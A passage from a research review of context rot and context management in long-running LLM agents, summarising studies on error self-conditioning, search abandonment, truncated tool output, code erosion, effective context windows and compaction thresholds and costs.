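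Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, remained nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell in the large models too. Every version had the same number of turns and nearly the same length, so the errors themselves caused this drop. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue an error-filled history with more errors.

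Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Current agents mostly use reasoning models, so they are probably less affected than the models in the main experiment. Still, an agent's mistakes often have lasting effects, as when a faulty edit stays in the code and later steps build on it.

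### Giving up early in long web searches

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of long agent histories. They gave four open-weight models a search tool, a page-reading tool and at most 100 turns per question. The questions came from BrowseComp (a sample of 100), BrowseComp-Plus (which uses a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web) and xbench-DeepSearch. Qwen3.5 had a context window of 256,000 tokens, and the other models had about 200,000.

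A separate model classified how each run ended, based on the answer and the last piece of reasoning before it. Its labels matched human annotators' labels in 98.7% of 300 runs. The table shows the percentage of BrowseComp runs that ended in each way.

| Model | Correct | Wrong but confident | Wrong and uncertain | Gave up |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8 | 8.0 | 19.6 | 38.6 |
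| GLM-5.0 | 44.6 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.0 | 11.6 | 33.6 | 19.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0 | 10.6 | 48.2 | 5.2 |

None of these runs hit the turn limit or the end of the window. The last two columns, which the researchers call inconclusive search failures, cover 45% to 58% of the runs, compared with 14% to 26% on the other two benchmarks. Xia and colleagues describe no countdown of remaining tokens in their setup, so the budget messages discussed earlier are probably not the cause.

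Inconclusive failures became much more common as the context grew, while confident wrong answers were more typical of short runs. Difficulty must explain part of this pattern, since hard questions take more searching. The researchers therefore grouped the questions by how often the same model solved them in five attempts. Even on questions a model solved at least 80% of the time, many failed runs ended inconclusively. The models were giving up on questions they could solve, but this doesn't prove that context length was the reason.

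Xia and colleagues also measured the share of a run's steps in which the model was struggling, meaning that its reasoning described repeated failures or a lack of progress. Runs with more struggling generally ended inconclusively more often than other runs of similar length, as did longer runs compared with shorter ones that had a similar share of struggling. Telling the model to keep searching, up to twice per run, barely helped. GLM-4.7's rate of inconclusive failures on BrowseComp went from 58.2% to 57.8%.

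Shortening the context had a much larger effect. In one test, Qwen3.5 summarised its history whenever the context reached a set length. The table shows the results on BrowseComp. Its first four columns of figures are percentages, except for tool calls, which are averages per question.

| Summary at | Correct | Inconclusive failure | No answer | Tool calls |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Never | 35.0 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
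| 64,000 tokens | 45.0 | 20.2 | 16.0 | 41.7 |
| 48,000 tokens | 45.2 | 7.2 | 26.4 | 50.6 |
| 32,000 tokens | 46.6 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 57.7 |

This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed the context and the model's behaviour changed with it. With a shorter context, the model kept searching, but it did not always find the answer. With summaries at 32,000 tokens, 38% of the runs ended without an answer, typically because they reached the turn limit. Accuracy rose by 10 points with the highest threshold, and the lowest threshold added less than two more. A summary both shortens the context and removes the record of failed attempts, so the test can't show whether the length or that record had led the model to stop searching.

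The best remedy depended on the model. Averaged over the three benchmarks, delegating searches to subagents raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 54.4% to 64.9%. For GLM-4.7, a weaker agent, summaries worked better, raising accuracy from 51.8% to 60.4%. The researchers also tried a remedy without changing the context. They ran each question eight times, discarded the runs that ended inconclusively and chose an answer from the rest. Discarding those runs added 2.6 to 4.9 points, depending on the model and on how they chose the answer.

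Shortening the history helped in these searches but hurt in Mittal's tasks, probably because Mittal's models needed their earlier results for the next operation, while a web search leaves behind pages and failed queries that the agent mostly no longer needs.

Xia and colleagues excluded closed models such as Claude and GPT because the reasoning of such models is usually encrypted. They also caution that the results may not apply to software development.

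### The same task with more data around it

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) keeps the agent's task the same and enlarges its environment, so that the agent has to take in more text. Success generally fell as the environment grew, and better context management recovered a substantial part of the loss.

*Beyond Memory* (2026) tested three models on this benchmark, with environment descriptions of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Most methods scored lower as the descriptions grew longer. The paper's own method, which continuously updates a record of the current situation and the unmet requirements, scored about the same from 96,000 to 256,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, it scored 10.7 to 16 points higher than the best alternative. Much of the decline therefore came from the model having to reconstruct the situation from a long history. A larger environment may also require more steps, so the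 benchmark doesn't fully separate the effects of more steps and more tokens.

The kind of text in the context also affects accuracy. *AgentLongBench* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply as sessions grow longer, but that the failures are "not explained by context length alone". At the same total length, models did worse when the answer was in dense tool logs, where they had to pick out the right fields and match them up. They also had trouble tracking a situation that changed over many steps.

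### Tool output that never reaches the model

An agent can also fail because its harness discarded evidence. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* measured this in an agent that diagnoses computer faults from Linux kernel traces, detailed logs of operating system activity. Across 720 runs, the largest prompt had about 23,000 tokens, or 5.75% of a 400,000-token window. Yet the harness had cut 3,827 of the 11,189 tool results, about a third, before the model saw them.

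The harness kept only the first 6,000 characters of each result. In the 742 calls whose results were cut, a list of containers (isolated environments that each run a program) that came late in the text reached the model 4.7% of the time, while an earlier list in the same results reached it 99.3% of the time.

The agent was more accurate on faults that appeared in the list that survived. These faults started a new process, and the agent diagnosed 40 to 55 of 60 correctly, depending on the test application and setup. Faults in containers that were already running appeared only in the list that was usually lost, and the agent diagnosed 0 to 24 of 60 correctly. The researchers had previously attributed this gap to the limits of kernel traces.

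They then ran an experiment with the first kind of fault, changing only how the harness handled tool results. The table shows medians over 15 runs per version, except for the number of correct diagnoses.

| Version | Correct | Tool calls | Computations | Findings per computation |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Repaired harness | 14 of 15 | 53 | 18 | 0.61 |
| Results cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 32 | 0.34 |
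| Results cut, field order reversed | 15 of 15 | 76 | 36 | 0.31 |

Reversing the fields removed the evidence but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, did not lower accuracy. The agent still found the faulty process every time, because that process was the most active and appeared at the top of other tables. Without the evidence, however, the agent made 43% more tool calls and twice as many computations.

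A fault with no such second route may be different. The researchers tested one using a trace from a real system with 21 containers. The cut removed all 128 records that could identify the culprit. The agent was right in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in 0 of 5 with the cut. If the cut made no difference, all three successes would fall in the repaired group by chance about one time in eight. The researchers write that whether the cut caused the drop in accuracy is "still an open question". The study covers only one harness, one model and one kind of task.

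Truncated tool output can look like context rot. As a project grows, its file listings and test logs get longer, so a fixed limit cuts more of them while sessions also get longer. Clearing the history would not restore the missing text. Two of the seven agent frameworks that the researchers examined also cut tool results by position. One keeps only the first 500 characters, and the other deletes the middle of any result longer than 20,000 characters.

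Removing tool output can also raise the total cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tool-output tokens raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

### What happens in long coding sessions

Two recent studies compare coding sessions that have the same task but different histories. *Switch-SWE* (2026) tested whether an agent can return to an unfinished task after working on others. The agent worked on the task either without interruption or in a session that also contained four other unfinished tasks from the same repository. Each task had its own copy of the code, so work on one could not damage another. On average, the agents' success rate on the original task was 11.5 percentage points lower in sessions with the other tasks.

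The task was the same in both versions, so difficulty can't explain the gap. The mixed sessions were presumably longer, but they also contained irrelevant files and plans that resembled the relevant ones, like the distractors in single-prompt tests. *Switch-SWE* also reports that selecting the current task's history and adding a short summary of its state improved results in OpenCode, which suggests the mixture is at least part of the problem.

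*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compares a resumed session with fresh ones that started from the same code. GPT-6.1 Sol had spent 8.2 hours rebuilding a program called delta and was passing 776 of 949 hidden tests. The resumed session gained no tests in the next hour. It compared its version with the original program 55 times, and 52 of those comparisons concerned syntax highlighting, the last open item in its notes. Two fresh sessions compared 37 and 22 different features in their first hour, while the resumed session compared 6. The fresh sessions passed more tests within half an hour.

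The code was identical, so something in the long session's history had narrowed its work. The narrowing began before the harness compacted the context, so a poor summary was not the original cause. However, this evidence comes from a single resumed run on one task. On two other programs the resumed session kept improving, and a fresh session's early lead was only about half a percentage point.

### Code that gets worse with an empty window

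A project can deteriorate even if every session starts with an empty history. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave agents 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints, each of which adds or changes requirements. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files, and later checkpoints add other languages, pattern matching and automatic fixes. At each checkpoint, the agent gets the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation.

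The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, fully passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. Across all agents, the core features worked at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start of a problem and 35.5% at the end.

To measure the quality of the code, the researchers gave each function a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

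Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function. Structural erosion is the share of a program's total weight that is in functions with complexity above 10. If a program has one function of complexity 12 with 100 lines (weight 120) and ten functions of complexity 3 with 16 lines and weight 12 each, its erosion is 50%. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded.

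Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function written by Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, because the model kept adding branches to it instead of writing helper functions. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 human-maintained Python repositories. It rose over time in only 53% of the repositories.

Prompts that warned against bloated code or asked for a plan first produced cleaner code at the start, but they mostly didn't slow the later decline. They also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average.

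These results show that clearing the context doesn't undo the effects of earlier work, because the agent still has to build on the code it wrote. They are weaker evidence that messy code causes the failures, because later checkpoints may be harder and no agent started one from clean code for comparison. Erosion also had almost no correlation with success at the next checkpoint (−0.018). Program size was a somewhat better predictor (−0.212) and correlated more strongly with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.502).

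## At what level of usage should a session be trimmed or restarted?

No single level fits every model and task, and little direct evidence supports the popular limits. In the most direct test so far, two models with million-token windows did about equally well whether the harness compacted the context at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. Trimming can also lower accuracy by removing material the agent still needs, so it is usually better to trim at the end of a task, or of a stage within it, than at a fixed usage level.

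### The rules and what they rest on

**One proposed limit is about 100,000 tokens.** Garrit (2026), in *Don't trust large context windows*, puts the border between a "smart zone" and a "dumb zone" there, whatever the advertised window. The terms come from a video. The post cites RULER and Chroma's report, but neither supports that border. On one RULER task, GPT-4o lost only about two points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, and Chroma describes a gradual decline. Willison quoted a Hacker News comment with the same number, but it was one user's impression of Gemini 2.5.

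The rule of keeping a session under half the context window has some research behind it, mostly on older models. *DYCP* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that effective context lengths typically don't exceed half the length a model was trained on. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B, which was trained for 128,000 tokens but used only about 64,000 effectively. The rule doesn't hold for every task. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested Claude on exact lookups by drug, target and assay, and found no weak spot in the middle up to 97.5% of the window.

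*MatClaw* (Zhang and Yakobson, 2026) **caps a million-token model at 200,000 tokens** in a materials-science agent. The paper cites the "lost in the middle" experiments, Chroma's report and its own internal needle tests, but neither of the two published studies singles out 200,000. For many Claude Code users, that number is the old window size. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* offers the command `/autocompact 200k` to people who want automatic compaction "where it used to be".

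Other suggested limits are higher still. SitePoint recommends intervening at 60% of the window, a figure its author calls a personal preference. BestHub's *Mastering Claude Code*, which summarises an Anthropic article, puts the start of context rot at 300,000 to 400,000 tokens, but the Anthropic article doesn't include that figure.

### A share of the window or a number of tokens?

For one model with a fixed window, a limit set as a share of the window can be converted to a limit in tokens, and vice versa. The two give different answers when the window changes. Under a half-window rule, OpenAI's July cut to Codex's input limit for GPT-5.6 would have moved the trimming point from 186,000 to 136,000 tokens, though the cut doesn't suggest that the model had become worse at using 150,000 tokens.

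In a guide to Claude Code, the consultancy PwC argues for percentage thresholds and keeps them at 50%, 70% and 90% for a million-token window, because it expects accuracy to decline along the same curve, stretched over more tokens. *DYCP* reports a comparison consistent with this. GPT-4o, with a 128,000-token window, struggled with 25,000-token dialogues, while GPT-4.1, with a million-token window, handled them much more reliably. But GPT-4.1 is also a newer model, so the window may not be the reason. The half-window rule would also have allowed GPT-4o 64,000 tokens, well past the length at which it struggled.

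Odriozola Schick (2026), in *The Root Theorem of Context Engineering*, argues for a token count instead. The proposed formula for the quality that remains after *P* tokens is

*F*(*P*) = 1 − *D* × *P* / 100,000,

where *D* is the loss per 100,000 tokens. From more than 60 sessions with Opus-class models, Odriozola Schick estimates *D* at 1% to 2%. A 5% loss would then come at 250,000 to 500,000 tokens. This is one person's estimate, and the same paper expects the real curve to be flat at first and then to drop steeply, which a straight line can't show.

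A token count is a better unit than a percentage, because the amount of competing text doesn't depend on the window size the provider advertises. The limit still has to be set for each model, since the same session can take 30% more tokens with a newer tokenizer. A percentage is also only as accurate as the window size it is based on. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini, listed with 400,000 tokens, rejected inputs of about 300,000 and some of about 250,000. The likely reason is that part of the 400,000 is reserved for output.

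### The effective context window

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, define the effective context window as the cutoff below the hard limit at which a model's reasoning "degrades in a way that is no longer desirable". To measure it, someone has to decide how much loss is acceptable. Let *A*(*ℓ*) be the accuracy on a given task with an input of *ℓ* tokens, *s* a short input length, *W* the window and *τ* the tolerance. The effective context window is then

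*L*\* = the largest *L* ≤ *W* such that *A*(*ℓ*) ≥ *A*(*s*) − *τ* for every *ℓ* from *s* to *L*.

The condition has to hold for every *ℓ* because accuracy can dip and then recover. If a model scores 90% on short inputs, 75% at 100,000 tokens and 88% at 200,000, a tolerance of five points gives an effective window below 100,000 tokens, because a growing session has to pass through the dip.

The effective window depends on the tolerance chosen. In Roig's document tests, with 32,000 tokens as the short-context baseline, Qwen3 Next lost 6.0 points of accuracy by 128,000 tokens and 11.2 by 200,000. Its effective window is below 128,000 tokens with a tolerance of five points, but between 128,000 and 200,000 with a tolerance of ten. GLM 4.7 lost only 3.2 points by 128,000. Because the definition measures only the drop in accuracy, GLM 4.7 has the longer effective window at five points, even though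 it was less accurate than Qwen3 Next at every length.

The research institute Epoch AI instead uses an absolute accuracy threshold, measuring the input length at which top models still reach 80%. On two benchmarks, that length grew more than 250-fold in nine months, so a fixed rule of thumb can go out of date within one or two model releases.

The effective window depends on the task as much as on the model. If a five-point drop in score is acceptable, Claude Mythos 5 has an effective window of a million tokens for finding a node's parents in GraphWalks, but a shorter one for the multi-step search.

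### Measuring it for one model and one task

A team can measure its own effective window with material it already has:

1. Write questions from real work whose answers a program can check, such as which function sets the session timeout. Use the same questions at every length.
2. Take the filler from saved sessions, including file reads, test logs and abandoned attempts. Remove anything that gives the answer away or makes two answers equally valid.
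3. Build prompts of several lengths, for example 10,000, 50,000, 100,000, 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000 tokens, counted with the model's own tokenizer.
4. Put the needed fact near the start, in the middle and near the end equally often at each length.
5. Use the reasoning setting of everyday work, turn compaction off, and check in the usage record that the whole prompt arrived.
6. Run each prompt several times, because the same model can pass and fail on the same input.

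These questions test a single answer. To test whole agent tasks, a team can copy the design that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used in *CompAct-Bench*. They kept only tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three runs, stopped a successful run partway, and restored the files to their state at that moment. The agent then continued from a summary and was allowed no more actions than the original run had needed from that point. Also running the continuation with the full history would show what trimming changes at that context length.

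### How many questions are enough?

To tell an accuracy of *p*₁ from an accuracy of *p*₂ with independent samples, the number of questions needed at each length is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting one that is. For 90% against 80%, this gives

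*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196.

A drop from 90% to 70% takes only 59 questions, and a drop from 90% to 85% takes about 680.

Asking 196 questions at each of the six lengths above takes about 306 million input tokens, which cost roughly $2,450 at Claude Fable 5.2's full price. Stopping at 200,000 tokens reduces the cost to about $560.

Asking the same questions at every length can reduce the number of questions needed. If 12% of the questions go from right to wrong as the input grows and 2% go from wrong to right, a paired test needs only about 108 questions to detect the ten-point drop. Repeated runs help less than the same number of new questions, because runs of one question tend to agree. If the correlation between runs is 0.5, three runs each of 131 questions (393 calls) give about as much information as 196 separate questions.

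Finding no significant drop doesn't prove that accuracy stayed within the tolerance. If accuracy on 196 questions is 90% at both context lengths, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still extends about six points either way. Confirming that accuracy stayed within a five-point tolerance therefore takes a larger sample than detecting a ten-point drop.

### Does the compaction point matter?

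Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested compaction thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. They ran coding agents in OpenCode on long tasks from three benchmarks: reproducing research papers (PaperBench), rebuilding programs (ProgramBench) and training small models (PostTrainBench).

The compaction threshold made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at a threshold of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 and above. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run, so any losses from summarizing could have added up.

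This is weak evidence against a strict 200,000-token cap for those two models. Salle and colleagues used only three papers, two programs and two runs per setting, and their thresholds ranged only from 16% to 38% of the million-token windows. A flat result could also mean that longer histories and more frequent summaries do similar harm.

### Masking, summarising and doing nothing

Harnesses can also shorten a session without a summary. Observation masking replaces old tool output with a short placeholder and keeps the model's reasoning and actions. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared masking with summarising and with leaving the history alone on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified. Masking kept the tool output of the last ten turns, while the summariser condensed 21 turns at a time and left the last ten intact. The table shows the percentage of bugs solved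 and the cost per bug.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summary | Cost, full | Cost, masking | Cost, summary |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 | $1.12 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.8 | $0.51 | $0.46 | $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 | 54.8 | 53.8 | $1.29 | $0.61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.0 | $0.41 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
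| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4 | 36.4 | 31.4 | $0.56 | $0.24 | $0.25 |

Masking and summaries both usually halved the cost and left the success rate about the same. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, whose bug-fixing success rate fell 4 percentage points with masking and 9 with summaries. Both drops were statistically significant. All of these models are from 2025.

A harness can also keep redundant text out of the history. Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found that 26% of Claude Sonnet 4's file reads repeated an earlier one. Each repeat leaves an extra, possibly outdated copy in the window. In their system, CORVUS, reading a file adds only a marker to the history. Before each step, the harness puts the current version of every registered file at the end of the prompt.

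Across four models and 573 tasks, CORVUS cut input tokens by 9% to 50%, and success rates changed by at most 1.4 points. It was also compared with methods that trim the history afterwards, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 382 tasks.

| Method | Solved | Input tokens per task | Steps |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Full history | 39.9% | 1.45 million | 41.5 |
| Dropping the oldest turns | 38.0% | 1.21 million | 40.3 |
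| Summarising | 39.5% | 1.04 million | 53.5 |
| CORVUS | 40.1% | 0.80 million | 27.9 |
| CORVUS and summarising | 36.7% | 0.64 million | 29.6 |

With summaries, the agent took 12 more steps, perhaps because it had to find information again, but still used 29% fewer tokens. Adding summaries to CORVUS saved the most tokens and had the lowest success rate. That rate was only 3.2 percentage points below the rate with full history, and it would take about 3,500 independent tasks per method to establish a difference that small.

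*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that token savings measured on one kind of work may not carry over to another. Its example is a method that cut peak token use by 26% to 54% and improved success on app, office and question-answering tasks, none of which involved a code repository.

### What trimming can break

Chen and colleagues found large losses from summaries. Twelve models each compressed a partial history to about a tenth of its length, and the same agent continued from each summary. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by the best model, Claude Opus 5. The effect depended on the kind of task and how far along it was. The last column shows runs in which the agent got the files in their state at that point but no summary.

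| Point of compaction | Web search | Coding | Coding, files only |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 25% of the run | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

In a web search, the findings exist only in the context, so summarizing later risks losing more of them. In coding, much of the progress is already in the files. Early in a coding task, having a summary was no better than having no summary.

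These figures probably overstate the harm in ordinary use. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has about a 50% chance of passing a filter that requires three successes in three runs, so some of the later failures would have happened anyway. The coding histories were also short, at most 5,500 tokens on average, and compressing them to a tenth leaves only a few hundred tokens.

When compaction summarizes a session, the summary tends to keep the goal but lose the rules. ProgramBench's instructions forbid copying the reference program, wrapping it, or using the internet. In Salle and colleagues' runs, about one of these three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real user sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build. Benchmarks mostly don't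 capture this loss, because their goal is fixed and the agent's progress is on disk.

Compaction happens before anyone knows what the next question will be. Tirmazi and colleagues tested this by putting 15,000 items in the context and telling Anthropic's compaction service that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given item had been on the list. Answers based on the summary were barely better than guessing. A Bloom filter, a simple data structure designed for this task, did much better in the same space.

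Harm from compaction is also hard to predict from what the agent was doing. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) uses recordings of 590 compactions, each replayed with and without the summary. In 344 of them, the agent's next three actions contained more errors or repeated calls with the summary. In one case, the summary described program variables that no longer existed, and four of five replays failed when the agent tried to use them. The best simple rule for postponing compaction avoided 21% of the harmful cases, compared with 16% for a random rule. The recordings come from one model with a 4,096-token window, so the rate of harm doesn't transfer to current agents.

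A model can still learn when to compact. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCompact*, trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model to compact when it finished a stage, such as between locating a bug and fixing it. The untrained model solved 30.4% of SWE-bench Verified with its full history and 28.8% when the harness forced compaction at 16,000 tokens. The trained model solved 39.6%, although its context stayed far below the 256,000-token window. Part of that gain comes from general coding practice, but the trained model did worse when the researchers ignored its requests to compact.

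### What trimming costs

With a prompt cache, changing a long history costs much more than rereading it. In a 200,000-token session on Claude Fable 5.2, rereading the cached history costs $0.04 per step. If the user compacts the session to 50,000 tokens, including the summary, startup material and a few reread files, those tokens cost up to $0.40 at the full input price. Rereading them then costs $0.01 per step, so compaction pays for itself after about 14 steps, not counting the cost of writing the summary.

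Masking can cost more than it saves if the harness does it at every step, because replacing an old output breaks the cache for everything after it. If masking shrinks a history from 100,000 tokens to 40,000, and 30,000 of those come after the replaced output, a step costs about $0.24 instead of $0.02. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) describes a SWE-agent setting that applies masking only every few steps, so that the beginning of the prompt stays the same in between.

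Anthropic points out that the cache expires after an hour on a subscription and after five minutes on an API key. Reading the 200,000 tokens to summarize them costs $0.04 while they are cached and $1.60 after the cache expires, so it's better to compact before taking a break. Going back to an earlier message keeps the cache because it only removes the end of the conversation.

Generating each new summary from the complete history would avoid summarizing earlier summaries, but it is expensive and slow. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that turning 800,000 tokens into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes.

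### Continue, compact, clear or delegate?

Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* (2026) ties the decision to the situation instead of the fill level:

| Situation | Advice |
| --- | --- |
| Same task, and the context is still relevant | Continue |
| The agent took a wrong path | Rewind to before the mistake and give a better instruction |
| Mid-task, with a lot of stale debugging or exploration | Compact, with a note on what to keep |
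| A new task | Clear the window and start again |
| The next step will produce much output but only the conclusion matters | Use a subagent |

Anthropic also recommends clearing the context when the user has corrected the same problem more than twice, because the failed attempts otherwise stay in it. The company makes an exception for closely related work, such as documenting a feature the agent has just written, because a new session would have to reread the same files. A subagent also starts without the conversation and may reread what the main session already has, which is unnecessary overhead for a small job.

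Some evidence supports starting new tasks in new sessions. *No Reset* (2026) compared agents that worked through a sequence of tasks in one session with agents that started each task fresh. On software tasks, every model's average score fell further when the continuous sessions had a million-token window. On another set of tasks, continuing in one session had effects even though the 200,000-token window never filled, so the user could not have relied on the fill level as a warning.

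Errors in the context can be a reason to restart a session at any length. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) describes "context poisoning", in which a model keeps returning to an error in its context. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours in an old Pokémon game looking for a drink that a guard wants only in the remake. A summary may carry such an error forward. Chen and colleagues observed summaries that presented tentative findings as settled conclusions, after which the agent stopped too early.

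Some practitioners distrust automatic compaction. Garrit objects that it comes too late and that an already weakened model writes the summary, and therefore opens a new session with a handwritten specification. In the workflow described on mejba.me, the agent writes the objective, constraints, changed files, open decisions and next step to a file, and the user then clears the window and starts from that file. Anthropic also describes the model as "at its least intelligent point when compacting", but it advises users to compact early, with a description of what comes next.

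Salle and colleagues found that later compaction did no measurable harm with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 up to 380,000 tokens, so their results don't support the worry about a weakened model, at least for those models and lengths. They do support writing the constraints in a file that the harness reloads, so that they remain available however many times the session is summarized. A rule that the user typed only once may be lost in the first summary.
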